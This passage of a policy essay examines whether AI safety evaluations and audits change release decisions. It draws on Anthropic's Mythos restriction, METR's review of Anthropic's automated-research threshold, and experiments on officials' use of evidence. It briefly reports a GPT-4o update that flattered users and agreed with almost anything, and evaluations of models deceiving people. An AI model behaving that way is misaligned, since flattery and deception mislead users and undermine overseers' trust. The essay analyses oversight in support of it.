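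Cooley's *Illinois SB 315 signals next phase of AI regulation* (2026) treats the Illinois audits as part of the remedy. It argues that regulators are moving from asking companies to document how they manage risk to asking them to demonstrate that their processes work as intended. That should catch a developer that ignores its own framework, but it won't help much if the developer faithfully follows a weak one.

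Publication can do more than an audit alone to expose weak frameworks. Illinois requires developers to publish both the framework and a redacted audit report, so an outside expert can point out that a threshold is too high even if the auditor had no duty to. California's AB 1405 requires auditors to tell the company what they could not assess and where they lacked access or evidence, much as SecureBio disclosed that it had four days with GPT-6 Astra. Anthropic's June 2026 proposals would go further. An outside evaluator would publish a review of each developer's latest risk report, including any disagreement with the developer's estimate of the risk. The evaluator would have to give an opinion on the risk, so confirming that the right documents exist would not be enough.

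The most direct protection against box-ticking is to set the consequence of a bad result before anyone knows the result. The AI Office can order a developer to reduce a risk that it finds, and Amodei's proposal would keep a model that failed its tests off the market. The new laws in Illinois and California have no equivalent, so a developer there could commission an evaluation, get an alarming result, report it accurately, pass its audit and still release the model on schedule.

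## The objection that developers publish results without acting on them

Some critics think developers almost everywhere already report alarming results and release their models anyway. They argue that such evaluation wastes effort and also does harm, because each alarming result that changes nothing makes the next one easier to ignore. If they are right, better tests and more independent testers won't help much, and wider use of evaluations could make things worse.

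### Leicht's four worries

Anton Leicht wrote *The AI Eval Political Economy* when o1, a model OpenAI released in 2024, was still current. Leicht wants evaluations to be central to AI policy but fears they will lose political support.

One worry is that many prominent evaluators share funders with the policy groups that campaign for evaluations, so those groups are in effect campaigning for their sister organisations' income. Leicht's example is Dan Hendrycks, who helped draft SB 1047, a California AI bill, and was also involved in Gray Swan, a company that sells evaluations. The conflict of interest was eventually resolved, but Leicht thinks it had already harmed the bill's supporters considerably. Leicht proposes that evaluators become ordinary businesses, and that government institutes and civil society groups, which would have no stake in the industry, decide what to order from them.

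Another is that evaluators and developers both benefit from dramatic findings. Journalists and social media users share the news that a model can do something frightening, but pay much less attention to how often it does it. A model that deceives people 1% of the time makes almost as good a headline as one that does so 50% of the time, so evaluators gain little attention by measuring the difference. For developers, an alarming result about a model's planning is also evidence that the model is good at planning. Leicht suspects that developers promote somewhat scary results for this reason, which makes evaluators look like part of the publicity.

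Leicht calls the next worry the "rabbit-duck problem", after the drawing that some people see as a rabbit and others as a duck. A typical result is that a model did something bad under certain conditions. People who were already worried focus on what the model did, while others focus on the conditions and reply that the testers practically told it to misbehave. Leicht thinks both sides have a point, since the ability to misbehave often comes with general improvement, but real users also give models bad instructions. As long as they read the same result differently, the two sides can't agree on a threshold for restricting a model. Leicht would put more weight on how a model tends to behave and on how much harm its help would add.

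The last worry is that people will get used to alarming results. When a developer releases a model despite such results, Leicht sees two possibilities. If the model is seriously dangerous, the release is a scandal and evaluators should be demanding that the developer stop. If the results only show where the technology is heading, the release is acceptable but the alarm was overblown. Leicht believes the second was true at the time. Evaluators lose credibility in both cases, and when a more dangerous model arrives, sceptics can point out that evaluators worried about o1 too.

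The objection overlooks the common case in which a developer responds to a result by adding safeguards and releasing the model. Anthropic did this with Mythos 5.1 because it could not tell whether the model had passed the CB-1 threshold. A result can justify precautions without justifying a ban, and those precautions can be reasonable even if they turn out to be unnecessary. But outsiders can only see that such a release is an appropriate response if someone states what the result calls for. Leicht therefore wants evaluations to lead to a recommendation, anywhere from "don't release this at all" to "release this with no limitations". Someone should also state whether the result concerns the model itself or the models likely to follow it.

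### Alfour's case for stopping

Gabriel Alfour advises ControlAI, a group that campaigns on extinction risks from AI. His *Why AI Evaluation Regimes Are Bad* goes much further than Leicht and suggests that ending the whole project may be right.

Alfour starts from a document in which Apollo Research explained how its work was supposed to reduce risk. The document's first two assumptions were that regulations require outside audits and require action when an evaluation is concerning. Alfour replies that no such regulation exists, so a company is free to ignore even a perfectly accurate warning. Evaluators also draw money and talent away from the campaign for laws that would require companies to act on their warnings.

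The other main argument is about the burden of proof. Drug makers have to show that a product is safe before they sell it. Alfour thinks AI evaluators reverse this, because the developer may carry on unless somebody demonstrates a danger. The UK AI Security Institute states that it does not aim to designate any system as "safe". If even the evaluators can't establish safety, a model that passes their tests has not met the standard a drug company must meet. The public may still think, because evaluators are involved, that somebody has checked the model is safe.

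One reader who replied to the essay listed laws that do exist, including the EU AI Act and California's SB 53, and credited evaluators with helping to get such laws passed. The same reader noted that the United States began requiring drug makers to prove safety and efficacy only in 1962, after a public outcry and decades of weaker laws. Another argued that legislators find it easier to make testing compulsory when organisations that can do it already exist. The EU can now order a developer to reduce a risk, so Alfour's claim about regulation is too sweeping for Europe, though it remains close to the truth in the United States.

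Torchbearer Community, which Alfour co-founded, published an introduction to evaluations that accepts much of this criticism but still calls evaluations the best view people have into leading models. Alfour, who has a declared interest in ControlAI, recommends that funders support it instead.

Part of the argument is Alfour's claim that no outside evaluation has ever forced a company to block, postpone or constrain a model before release. Developers' actions provide mixed evidence for this.

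### Mythos in April 2026

Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview in April 2026. The company reported that the model had found thousands of serious software vulnerabilities, including some in every major operating system and web browser. According to Torchbearer Community, the model scored 100% on Cybench, a benchmark of professional hacking challenges.

Anthropic decided against a general release and gave the model to selected organisations. It said it did this to give people who defend software time to find and fix flaws before attackers had equally good tools. Platformer's *The Trump administration's AI doomer moment* reported that roughly 50 companies had access and that the White House opposed Anthropic's plan to raise the number to 120.

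Anthropic's restriction of Mythos is an instrumental use of a test result. Had the model been mediocre at hacking, Anthropic would presumably have sold it to everyone, as it had earlier models. The restriction also outlasted the first alarm. When Anthropic released Mythos 5.2 in November, Observer's *Dario Amodei Undeterred by Claude's Growing Costs as Anthropic Begins IPO Journey* (2026) noted that access was still limited to vetted organisations, as with Mythos 5.1. If the habituation Leicht describes had set in, the restriction would have quietly disappeared.

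Alfour could still fairly answer that the deciding results came from Anthropic's own work, and that nobody made the company act on them. Anthropic said at the time that its safety policy had not required it to hold the model back. A model supposedly too dangerous to sell is also excellent publicity, which is Leicht's point about dramatic findings. Anthropic may also have lacked the computing power to serve everyone. Platformer reports that the White House worried about having enough capacity for government customers, though Anthropic denied this was a problem. The public evidence doesn't show which of these reasons explains the decision, but a company that wanted only publicity could have had it and still sold the model more widely.

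### OpenAI and Google DeepMind

In 2025, test results led some developers to add safeguards to new models, including OpenAI's ChatGPT agent, which can carry out tasks on a computer, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Deep Think.

Delays are rarer. In July 2025, OpenAI postponed a model that anyone would be able to download and modify, to run more safety tests. It trained a version to be as dangerous as possible, concluded that even this version fell short of its danger threshold, and released the model in August. Because the tests supported the release, the case can't show what OpenAI would have done with a bad result.

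In another case, OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o in April 2025 even though some of its expert testers felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off. The automated evaluations looked fine and users in a small trial liked the new version, and OpenAI gave these results more weight than the testers' impressions. The updated model turned out to flatter people and agree with almost anything. OpenAI withdrew the update within days and later said that launching it was the wrong decision.

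Outsiders sometimes can't tell whether a developer acted on its results. Google made an experimental version of Gemini 2.5 Pro available in March 2025 and published its model card, a shorter equivalent of a system card, about three weeks later. Testing may have shaped that release, but outsiders couldn't read the results at the time.

In these cases, test results changed the terms of a release much more readily than they stopped one. The results had more effect than Leicht's fourth worry implies, but much less than Alfour wants.

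### METR at Anthropic, autumn 2026

In the autumn of 2026 an outside evaluator closely examined a developer and criticised what it had published about how fast AI was speeding up AI research. The developer changed its position within a week. If models help build their successors, dangerous abilities could arrive before anyone has safeguards ready.

Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy includes a capability threshold for automated AI research. Zinner (2026) explains in *Derived from Lagging Indicators* that it can be met in two ways. The first is a model that could replace all the company's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The second is a doubling in the pace of progress, so that one year brings as much improvement as two years would have at the earlier rate. Automation, rather than more staff or computing power, must plausibly explain a substantial part of the doubling,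 and the trend must seem likely to bring further acceleration. The threshold applies if Anthropic observes or expects the doubling.

In a review published in May, METR (2026) had already judged that Anthropic's February risk report did not adequately support its conclusion on this subject. The report relied on a survey of 16 staff, which METR thought was too small and too loosely worded to show much. METR also thought the report did not account for the possibility that AI could speed up research considerably before it could do all of it.

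The August risk report did address acceleration. Benzinga's *Anthropic Raises AI Risk Concerns as Claude Models Show Early Signs* (2026) summarised it as saying that AI had made research significantly faster, but not yet twice as fast. METR read a private version, which Brinsa's *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (2026) compares with the public one. In the private version, Anthropic's central estimate of the speedup was just below two. The company thought this was more likely too high than too low, but called it "plausible" that the true figure exceeded two.

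METR calculated from the private figures that one indicator implied an acceleration of 1.97. At that pace, a year's work produces about 11 days less than two years of ordinary progress. "Less than two" is accurate, but most readers would imagine a much larger gap, and METR thought "roughly two" would have been more informative. KSL's *Anthropic rapidly accelerating AI development amid slowdown calls, research group says* reports that METR concluded the public report "overall understates" the acceleration.

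The criticism was narrow, since METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agreed that the models of mid-July posed a low risk of catastrophe. METR found it plausible that the models had crossed the threshold by then, but Zinner notes that most of the relevant researchers at METR and Anthropic leaned towards thinking they hadn't.

METR published this review on 5 November together with a much larger study, *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026). METR staff had worked at Anthropic from 12 August to 29 October. They held about 15 interviews and saw benchmark scores for unreleased models, figures on computing power and staff numbers, and forecasts for a future model. They concluded that Anthropic was probably improving its models on well-specified tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October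 2025, though a figure of 1.3 or 3 times would not have surprised them.

The main public evidence is an index that combines many benchmark scores into one scale. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* reported that since October 2025 the index had risen 1.9 times as fast as before, with a 95% range from 1.5 to 2.8. METR was confident that faster growth in training compute wasn't the reason, and thought AI assistance probably explained most of the current acceleration. In informal polls and interviews, staff who used the most capable internal model rated themselves, on average, about 12 times as productive as they would have been without AI. METR found such answers hard to interpret. The answers also measure individual productivity rather than the pace of research, which slow experiments can hold up however quickly each person works.

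The estimate depends on what METR compared. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable methods gave estimates from 1.1 to 2.9. Including models from all developers gave 1.4. Anthropic's early scores may have been too low, which would make its later progress look faster than it was, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than other companies' models. With a range this wide, no measurement could establish whether Anthropic was above or below two, so somebody had to make a judgement, much as Anthropic's staff did with CB-1.

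### The redactions

Readers can't check that judgement themselves. Anthropic had the right to remove any non-public information from METR's report, and it removed most of the evidence METR had found most informative. METR could disclose the removals, say which conclusions depended on the missing material, and state its overall conclusions freely. But it warned that the public would have to rely on its judgement much more than was ideal for such important questions.

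Sam McCandlish, the Anthropic co-founder who oversees the policy, accepted that the redactions made METR's work harder to check. In a post reproduced in ETV Bharat's *Anthropic Is Rapidly Accelerating AI Development Amid Slowdown Calls* (2026), McCandlish argued that publishing exactly what was driving the acceleration would give away commercial secrets and show other developers how to go faster, which would worsen the risks METR worries about.

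That is a reasonable argument against telling everybody. It is a weaker one against telling a government. Under the tiered sharing that Canada's AI safety institute recommends, a government testing body could read the full report and tell a minister whether the hidden evidence supports the conclusion. Zvi Mowshowitz, in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, praises Anthropic for allowing the investigation at all and suggests that Congress should demand the complete version. (RSI stands for recursive self-improvement, the process in which AI builds better AI.)

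### The statement of 10 November

Anthropic was preparing to sell shares to the public at the time, so its position on the threshold appears in legal filings as well as in its safety documents.

| Date in 2026 | Document | Anthropic's position |
|---|---|---|
| August | Public risk report | Research is faster, but not yet twice as fast |
| 26 October | Share prospectus | The company might not notice a significant acceleration until after it had happened |
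| 2 November | First amendment | It "may imminently meet" the threshold, and had failed to notice an acceleration in time in the past |
| 9 November | System card for Mythos 5.2 | This model has not met the threshold, though the assessment is uncertain |
| 10 November | Second amendment | The company has met the threshold |

The last two rows are compatible. Anthropic based the determination of 10 November on its overall rate of progress and on what it expected from future models, not on what it had observed from current ones. It drew the distinction Leicht had asked for between the model and the trajectory, but did so in two documents with different readers. Zinner found no separate announcement in the company's newsroom or on its policy page.

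A company has good reason to act on expectations. If it waits for benchmark scores, it will be late, because they show that research has sped up only after that research has produced better models. But outsiders can check a forecast less easily than a score, and METR listed forecasts for future models among the things it was unable to share. In the filing, Anthropic doesn't specify which models it has in mind or how much acceleration it expects.

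Meeting the threshold did not oblige Anthropic to stop or slow down, though an earlier version of its policy might have. Semafor's *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development* reports that the company had pledged to stop training a model that reached a certain threshold unless it could be sure of safety. Anthropic dropped that pledge in February 2026, partly because it saw little sense in binding itself while competitors pressed ahead. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* explains that under the new version, a company at the automated-research threshold commits to pursue the relevant goals in a public safety roadmap.

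Those goals have some substance. Anthropic plans to record critical development work, use AI to look for worrying behaviour by insiders, including AI systems, and systematically test whether its models are trying to do what people intend. It also wants its internal testers to become better at breaking its safeguards than all the participants in its public bug bounties combined. The company recommends stricter measures for the whole industry, but wrote that it "cannot commit to following them unilaterally". It had released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 the day before the announcement. The filing that announced the threshold also set a price range for the shares.

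Alfour would probably see this as a warning that nobody had to respond to. Leicht might call it a good example of habituation, since Anthropic declared that it had met one of its most serious thresholds and carried on much as before. The determination does commit Anthropic to work it can be held to, and less than a month has passed. The threshold has changed what the company says it will do, but there is no public evidence yet that it has changed a release.

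### How much METR had to do with it

The order of events is consistent with METR having influenced Anthropic's decision. METR published its estimate on a Thursday, and the following Tuesday Anthropic announced that it had met the threshold. In between, Ajeya Cotra of METR said publicly that the company appeared to have crossed it already. METR may also have influenced Anthropic before its findings were public. Its staff had spent 11 weeks with Anthropic's researchers, and the company had to read METR's full report of about 100 pages to decide what to redact. Anthropic could well have known the main conclusions by the time of the first amendment, four days after METR finished its work there.

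But Anthropic was already moving in this direction. It had written privately in August that a doubling was plausible, and it warned investors in the first amendment, three days before METR published (UA.News, *Anthropic may soon reach the AI self-improvement threshold*). McCandlish wrote that Anthropic had started the process with METR earlier in the year because it expected progress to keep accelerating, and that many of METR's conclusions matched McCandlish's own. Anthropic and METR had much the same data, so they could have reached the same view independently. Anthropic was also about to sell shares, which gave it a strong legal reason to disclose a known risk, since investors can sue over omissions.

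If METR had estimated an acceleration of 1.2, Anthropic would have found it awkward to announce five days later that it had met the threshold, and might have waited. So METR's work probably made the statement easier to issue, and may have hastened it. No public evidence shows that Anthropic would have decided differently without METR. Drafts of the filings from before August, or a plain statement from Anthropic that METR had changed the company's mind, would be much better evidence of METR's influence.

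METR's effect on what outsiders know is much clearer. Without the review, nobody outside Anthropic would have learned that "less than two" meant 1.97.

### Companies named in an audit, and companies left out

METR assessed only one developer, so there is no second company to compare it with to judge what would have happened without the assessment. An older study of face analysis came closer to having such a comparison.

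In 2018 Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru published *Gender Shades*, an audit of software that classifies a person's gender from a photograph. They tested products from IBM, Microsoft and Megvii, the Chinese company behind Face++, on pictures of members of parliament from Africa and Europe. All three did worst on women with darker skin. *Actionable Auditing* (2019), by Inioluwa Deborah Raji and Buolamwini, repeated the test in August 2018 and added Amazon and Kairos.

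| Company | Named in the first audit? | Error rate for darker-skinned women, first audit | Error rate, August 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|
| IBM | Yes | 34.7% | 17.0% |
| Microsoft | Yes | 20.8% | 1.5% |
| Megvii (Face++) | Yes | 34.5% | 4.1% |
| Amazon | No | Not tested | 31.4% |
| Kairos | No | Not tested | 22.5% |

All three named companies released new versions within seven months of the audit, and their error rates for darker-skinned women fell by 18 to 30 percentage points. Amazon and Kairos, which the audit had not named, were making about as many errors in 2018 as the named companies had made before their updates. Raji and Buolamwini took this as evidence that publicly naming companies pushes them to fix their products.

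That may well be right, but a comparison of five companies can't establish it. The companies weren't randomly assigned to be named or left out, and they differed in other ways. The study has no earlier scores for Amazon and Kairos, so it can't show how much they improved over the same period. The named companies may already have been working on better versions. They also knew what kind of test they had failed, so their systems may have improved more on photographs like those in the audit than on the pictures their customers use.

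Even if naming did cause the improvement, the companies had to do relatively little. They could fix the fault by updating a product they were already selling, which also made it better for customers. Holding back a new AI model means giving up sales while competitors catch up, so a developer that would quickly repair a fault after bad publicity might still refuse to delay a release.

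## Do officials change their decisions when shown good evidence?

The face-analysis audits could not show whether naming a company made it improve, because nobody had chosen at random which companies to name. Experiments on officials can avoid this problem by choosing at random who sees a piece of evidence. If those people later act differently from the others, the evidence is probably the reason. Economists and political scientists have run such experiments with mayors, state legislators and aid officials. Only one of the main experiments concerned AI policy, and none used test results from an AI model, so how far the findings apply to AI depends on how similar the decisions studied are to decisions about AI.

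### Wanting evidence and believing it

In *How Research Affects Policy*, Hjort, Moreira and colleagues (2021) ran two experiments with officials from 2,150 Brazilian municipalities. One measured how much officials value research. At conferences in 2017 and 2018, 764 officials, almost half of them mayors, guessed how much a programme for young children would improve cognitive skills in their own municipality. Each had 100 lottery tickets for a trip to the United States and could then buy the result of a real study with them. On average they offered 45 tickets, worth about $36, and 99% of the officials offered something.

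The Brazilian officials offered about 9% more for large studies than for small ones, and in a follow-up survey most of those who preferred large studies said it was because they were more statistically precise. They did not offer more for studies from Colombia and Jamaica than for studies from the United States, although Hjort and colleagues had expected them to find evidence from other developing countries more relevant. They might have offered more for a Brazilian study, but no comparable one existed.

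On average, officials who saw a study's result moved their estimate about a third of the way towards it. An official who had expected a gain of 0.4 and learned that a study had found 0.1 would typically move to 0.3. But about 28% of officials did not move at all and 15% moved away from the result, though answers came in steps of 0.1, which hid some small changes and exaggerated others.

The officials were much less sensitive to sample size than a statistician would be. The Colombian study had 1,420 participants and the Jamaican one had 130. If only sample size mattered, a statistician would have given the Colombian result about 11 times as much weight as the Jamaican one, relative to their earlier opinion. The officials gave it 1.8 times as much. Hjort and colleagues can't say whether the officials trusted the large study too little or the small one too much.

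Vivalt and Coville (2023), in *How Do Policymakers Update Their Beliefs?*, found a similar weakness among 400 people at workshops and offices of the World Bank and the Inter-American Development Bank. About a fifth were policymakers, and the rest were aid staff and researchers. Participants estimated a programme's effect, saw invented results, and estimated it again. The study randomly varied whether the results were better or worse than the person had expected, and how wide the margins of error were. Participants paid too little attention to the margins of error, though they responded better to sample sizes. They also changed their estimates more after results that were better than expected than after results that were worse.

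Policymakers started out more certain than researchers, although they said they knew less about the programmes. But the two groups did not differ significantly in how they misread the results, so research training doesn't seem to prevent these mistakes.

Experiments have produced conflicting results on whether officials favour good news, with Hjort and colleagues finding no such tendency. If officials do favour it, a minister who hopes a model is safe would give a clean evaluation result too much weight.

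Party loyalty may not stop officials from accepting good evidence. In *Do Policy Makers Listen to Experts?*, Lee (2021) gave US state and local policymakers expert findings on three disputed policies, and they moved towards the evidence whether or not it suited their side. The study was a survey, so it measured what they believed and preferred, and they didn't have to defend a changed position to colleagues or voters.

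Given these results, a more careful test will probably persuade a minister only slightly more than a careless one, so better measurement is a slow way to win acceptance. But because ministers give careless tests nearly as much weight as careful ones, somebody has to remove the bad results before ministers see them. People who put rigour first have long argued for this.

### What mayors did after a 45-minute talk

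The other Brazilian experiment measured whether mayors acted on evidence. At a national convention in late 2016, Hjort and colleagues invited 881 of the 1,818 mayors present, chosen at random, to a session on raising local tax revenue. A local instructor explained that letters reminding people to pay their taxes had worked in several trials. In Peru, for example, simple letters had raised compliance by 10%. The mayors saw a sample letter and took home a printed summary. Between 15 and 24 months later, interviewers who did not know which mayors had been invited phoned the municipalities. About 32% of municipalities in the uninvited group were sending reminders. Attending the session raised that share by 10.3 percentage points.

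That is the effect of attending, and the effect of being invited was much smaller. Only 37.9% of the invited mayors came. Hjort and colleagues could not simply compare them with the mayors who stayed away, because those who came were younger and more likely to have a degree, and may have been keener on new ideas. They compared everyone they had invited with everyone they had not, and divided the difference by the difference in attendance. Reversing that sum gives the effect of an invitation:

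10.3 points × 0.38 ≈ 4 points

For every 100 mayors invited, about 38 came and about four extra municipalities sent reminders. An evaluator planning to brief ministers should keep the figure of four in mind, because most of those invited may not come.

The estimate is also imprecise, with a standard error of 5.3 points and a 95% range from no effect to about 21 points. Tax officials, who had less reason than mayors to please the researchers, gave answers that implied almost the same effect, which is somewhat reassuring.

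It is harder to tell whether the evidence itself persuaded the mayors. Some may only have learned that reminder letters existed. Hjort and colleagues think this can't be the whole explanation, since a third of municipalities already used the letters, and mayors who attended had more accurate beliefs about how well they worked. But no group of mayors heard a recommendation without the research behind it, and Hjort and colleagues accept that a recommendation alone might have worked as well.

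The experiment fits the view that evaluators should start from a decision. The researchers first asked 60 mayors what concerned them, then chose a measure that mayors controlled, could afford and had a reason to want. This largely resembles Wei's advice to test what officials care about and can act on. But every mayor at the session heard about the same measure, so the experiment can't show how much the choice of measure contributed to the result.

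### Routine as a condition of adoption

Officials often don't use evidence, even when they helped to produce it. *Bottlenecks for Evidence Adoption* (DellaVigna, Kim and Linos, 2024) followed up 73 randomised trials that 30 US cities ran between 2015 and 2019 with the Behavioural Insights Team, which helps governments apply behavioural science. Each trial tested the wording or design of a message to residents, such as a letter urging people to pay overdue fines.

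Conditions strongly favored adoption. City staff helped design the messages, and the city's lawyers and communications teams could object before the trial began. The changes cost little, the evidence came from the city's own residents, and staff received a short, non-technical report. Years later, DellaVigna and colleagues asked every department whether it had gone on to use a message from its trial, and found that departments had done so in 20 of the 73 cases (27%).

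The strength of the evidence made little difference to whether cities adopted a message. They adopted 25% of the messages that had no effect or a harmful one, 25% of those with a positive but statistically uncertain effect, and 30% of those with a clear benefit. Adoption was higher for messages with larger effects, at 38% in the top third by effect size and 17% in the bottom third, but with so few trials this difference could be chance.

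What mattered most was whether the city had been sending the message before the trial. If it had, and the trial only changed the wording or design, the city adopted the new version 67% of the time. If the trial had introduced a new message, the rate was 12%. The published percentages imply these counts:

| | Adopted after a clear benefit | Adopted without a clear benefit |
|---|---|---|
| City already sent the message | 9 of 10 trials | 5 of 11 trials |
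| Message was new | 1 of 23 trials | 5 of 29 trials |

The bottom left of the table is the most discouraging part. Cities had good evidence that 23 new messages worked, and they kept one.

DellaVigna and colleagues blame organisational inertia. When a city already sends a yearly letter, someone has the job of sending it, and changing the text takes little effort. If the letter was new, the city has to find staff and time to send it again after the trial. Cities that dropped a new message had usually stopped sending anything, rather than choosing a different version.

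The cities did not decide at random which trials would use existing messages, so something else could explain the gap. Printing costs don't seem to explain it, because the gap was about the same for emails and texts as for paper. Differences between well-run and badly run cities don't seem to explain it either, because the gap also appeared between trials in the same city. But departments that already send a message could differ from others in ways nobody measured.

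Before the results were public, 118 people, mostly researchers, government workers and staff of similar behavioural teams, predicted what the cities had done. Their average guess for overall adoption was 32%, which is close. But they expected adoption to be only 11 percentage points higher for existing messages, and the actual difference was 55 points. Government workers came closer, predicting 22 points. The forecasters also overestimated how much effect size mattered, expecting adoption to rise from 13% in the bottom third of effect sizes to 49% in the top third.

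When DellaVigna and colleagues surveyed city officials about what would help, the officials put priority from senior decision-makers first, and stronger evidence and reminders last. One respondent said that evaluation is added to people's regular jobs, so unless their manager expects it, "it falls off their priority list".

Other evidence shows signs of the same pattern. DellaVigna and colleagues cite a study of projects funded by the US aid agency, which found that projects using existing distribution networks were three times as likely to spread widely. They also reanalysed the Brazilian data and found that the session seemed to have more effect on municipalities already sending letters, though another model fits those data about as well.

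This study suggests that rigour and fit influence officials less than they seemed to. Every trial dealt with a choice that the city had said it faced, yet the cities left nearly three-quarters of the messages unused. An evaluator who designs tests around decisions should therefore also ask who will have to act on the result, and at which meeting. Rigour seems to matter most when someone already has to make the decision. Among existing messages, cities adopted nine of the ten that clearly worked and five of the eleven that didn't. With only 21 trials, this difference could be partly luck, but it is plausible because someone who has to choose a wording anyway has little reason not to choose the best one.

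The five adoptions without a clear benefit show that a routine can lead officials to adopt weak results as well as strong ones. That did little harm with letters about fines, but a release committee that routinely accepted weak safety tests could do a great deal of harm.

For AI, this suggests adding evaluations to decisions that organisations already make on a schedule. A developer whose safety staff present results before every release can add one more test to the agenda. A purchasing department can add a question to a form it already sends to suppliers. A one-off study such as Hong and colleagues' laboratory trial is more like a new letter, because nobody has to respond to it unless a government regularly reviews that kind of evidence.

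Supporters of legal mandates tend to stress fines, but the study also gives them a better argument, which is that a yearly audit makes dealing with the results somebody's job. It is less certain that this person will act on the results, because the cities with working routines were free to choose and had little at stake.

### The same facts from different people

Two experiments in a southern US state tested whether briefings change what legislators support. In the first, *Legislating while Learning* (Zelizer, 2018), a staff member of the legislature's veterans' caucus met 76 legislators and briefed each on four bills, which Zelizer chose at random from 16 on veterans' affairs. The staffer explained the problem, the current law, the proposed change and its cost, without recommending a vote. Legislators publicly sponsored 13.5% of the bills they were briefed on and 8.1% of the others.

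One of the bills contained a serious drafting error. Legislators who had heard about the error in a briefing were 17 percentage points less likely to vote for the bill than the rest, 93% of whom supported it. Of these experiments, this case is the most similar to officials receiving an alarming AI test result, because the briefing gave legislators a reason to withhold support from a popular bill, and some of them did. However, the evidence comes from a single bill, which Zelizer singled out only afterwards.

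The briefings mainly affected legislators who already tended to support the sponsor's bills. They also filled a gap, since the state had no veterans' committee and no registered lobbyist for veterans. A minister deciding about AI hears from many lobbyists, so one more briefing may make less difference.

A year later, the same staffer took part in an experiment that compared two messengers. *The Limits of Lobbying* (Camp, Schwam-Baird and Zelizer, 2023) assigned some legislators to the staffer and others to a citizen advocate, a disabled veteran who knew the legislature well. Both gave the same information in face-to-face meetings. The staffer's briefings raised support for the bills by about 4 points, but the advocate's had no detectable effect.

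Camp and colleagues also ran three experiments in a northern state, where lobbyists for colleges sent research summaries to about 200 legislators at a time and asked them to post support for funding on Twitter. The summaries made no detectable difference. These experiments are weaker evidence because some legislators probably never read the emails, and in the last experiment nobody in either group posted anything.

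The comparison of the staffer and the advocate supports the view that acceptance depends on who presents the results, although it involved only one person of each kind. The staffer worked inside the legislature and the advocate had a cause. Either fact could explain the difference, so the comparison doesn't show that independence was the reason. If the reason was that the staffer worked inside the legislature, even an evaluator with no ties to developers might do better to brief a committee's staff and let them explain the findings to its members.

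### Getting a legislator's attention

The experiment on AI policy measured engagement, a more modest outcome than support. In *Narratives and Expert Information in Agenda-setting*, Schiff and Schiff (2023) worked with an AI think tank to email more than 7,300 US state legislative offices. Some emails told a story, some gave expert information, and the rest, for comparison, described the organisation. The researchers recorded whether people clicked links to further material, and whether they registered for and attended a webinar. Expert information raised engagement by 28% and stories raised it by 34%, but Schiff and Schiff treat the two as equally effective.

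Those are relative increases, so if 5 in every 100 offices had responded to the plain email, about 6.4 would have responded to expert information and 6.7 to a story. The emails also stressed either competition over technology or the ethics of AI, and legislators were equally interested in both.

*In shaping AI policy, stories about social impacts are just as important* (Schiff and Schiff, 2024), a summary for general readers, describes stories as just as persuasive as expert information. That goes too far, because a click on a link doesn't show how a legislator will vote. Staff may open a link because they agree with it, want to prepare an objection, or are curious. Stories can also reduce support. Winett, Niederdeppe and colleagues (2021) found that they can undermine state legislators' support for childcare policies.

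For evaluators, the result mostly applies to the first few lines of a message. A story about how a model could help someone grow a virus will probably get as many readers as the model's virology score, so an evaluator loses little by opening with the story. The experiment can't show what those readers would do about the model, or whether they would notice that the story was based on a poor test.

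It also dates from late 2021, when legislators heard much less about AI than they do now. Offices in states with less experience of AI policy engaged more, which suggests that interest may fade as the subject becomes familiar. Early AI policymaking in the United States looked bipartisan, and Schiff asks in *How New Issues Become Polarized* whether it will stay that way. If AI becomes a party issue, legislators may care more about who sent an email than about what it says.

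### From a tax letter to a delayed model

A reminder letter costs little, brings in money for the mayor to spend, and has no organised opponents. A developer that has to delay a model loses sales, and it can hire lobbyists and threaten to take its business elsewhere. If the delay works, the minister can't point to the outbreak or cyberattack that it prevented. Holding back an AI model is more expensive, more technical and more politically sensitive than sending a letter, and Hjort and colleagues warn that officials may be slower to act on evidence when any of these is true of a policy.

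The evidence also differs. The trials had measured the effect of sending letters, so the mayors learned what would happen if they acted. An AI evaluation usually measures the danger but not the effect of a remedy. A minister who fully believes that a model does well on virology questions could still reasonably hesitate, because he or she wouldn't know how much safer the public would be if the government restricted the model, or whether a rival's model would take its place.

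Mayors could also order the letters themselves, and had more than a year to do it. CAISI can't order anyone to do anything, and a government may have only days before a release. Most of the officials in these experiments had already shown some interest in evidence by coming to a session, attending a workshop or asking for a trial.

Most of these differences make it harder for evidence to change decisions about AI, so the 10-point rise and the 27% adoption rate probably overstate how often a test result would stop a release. But the higher stakes give officials more reason to act on evidence. A minister may ignore a finding about tax letters without worrying, but would later have to explain ignoring a warning about biological weapons. None of the experiments tested how officials respond when a mistake could be catastrophic.

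We can learn even less from the experiments about the executives who decide on releases. DellaVigna and colleagues list a few studies of companies, with mixed results. None of ten sites of a US car rental company began varying prices with the age of the car. About 14% of 132 football makers in Pakistan took up a more efficient way of making balls. Textile plants in India were using 46% of the management practices that consultants had introduced nine years earlier. These companies could expect to make money by using the evidence, whereas a developer that delays a model because of a test usually expects to lose money.

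Many decisions about AI are more like the tax letter, however. A hospital can ask a supplier for one more test, an agency can require staff to check a system's answers, and a developer can tighten a safeguard it already has. These steps are fairly cheap, the person in charge can usually order them, and they fit into existing work. The US government could test directly whether evidence changes such decisions, using the purchasing checklists that the General Services Administration and CAISI plan to produce. It could give the checklists to a randomly chosen group of agencies a year before the others, then compare which AI systems the two groups bought and which they turned down because of a test result.

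## Do headline numbers inform or mislead people who cannot check them?

Most of the officials in those experiments received the evidence as a few simple figures. The Brazilian mayors could not redo the tax-letter trials they heard about, and a minister who reads "Nearly three times the expert score in virology" is in the same position. In *Trust in Numbers*, the historian Theodore Porter (1995) proposed an explanation of why people who can't check the work so often get numbers.

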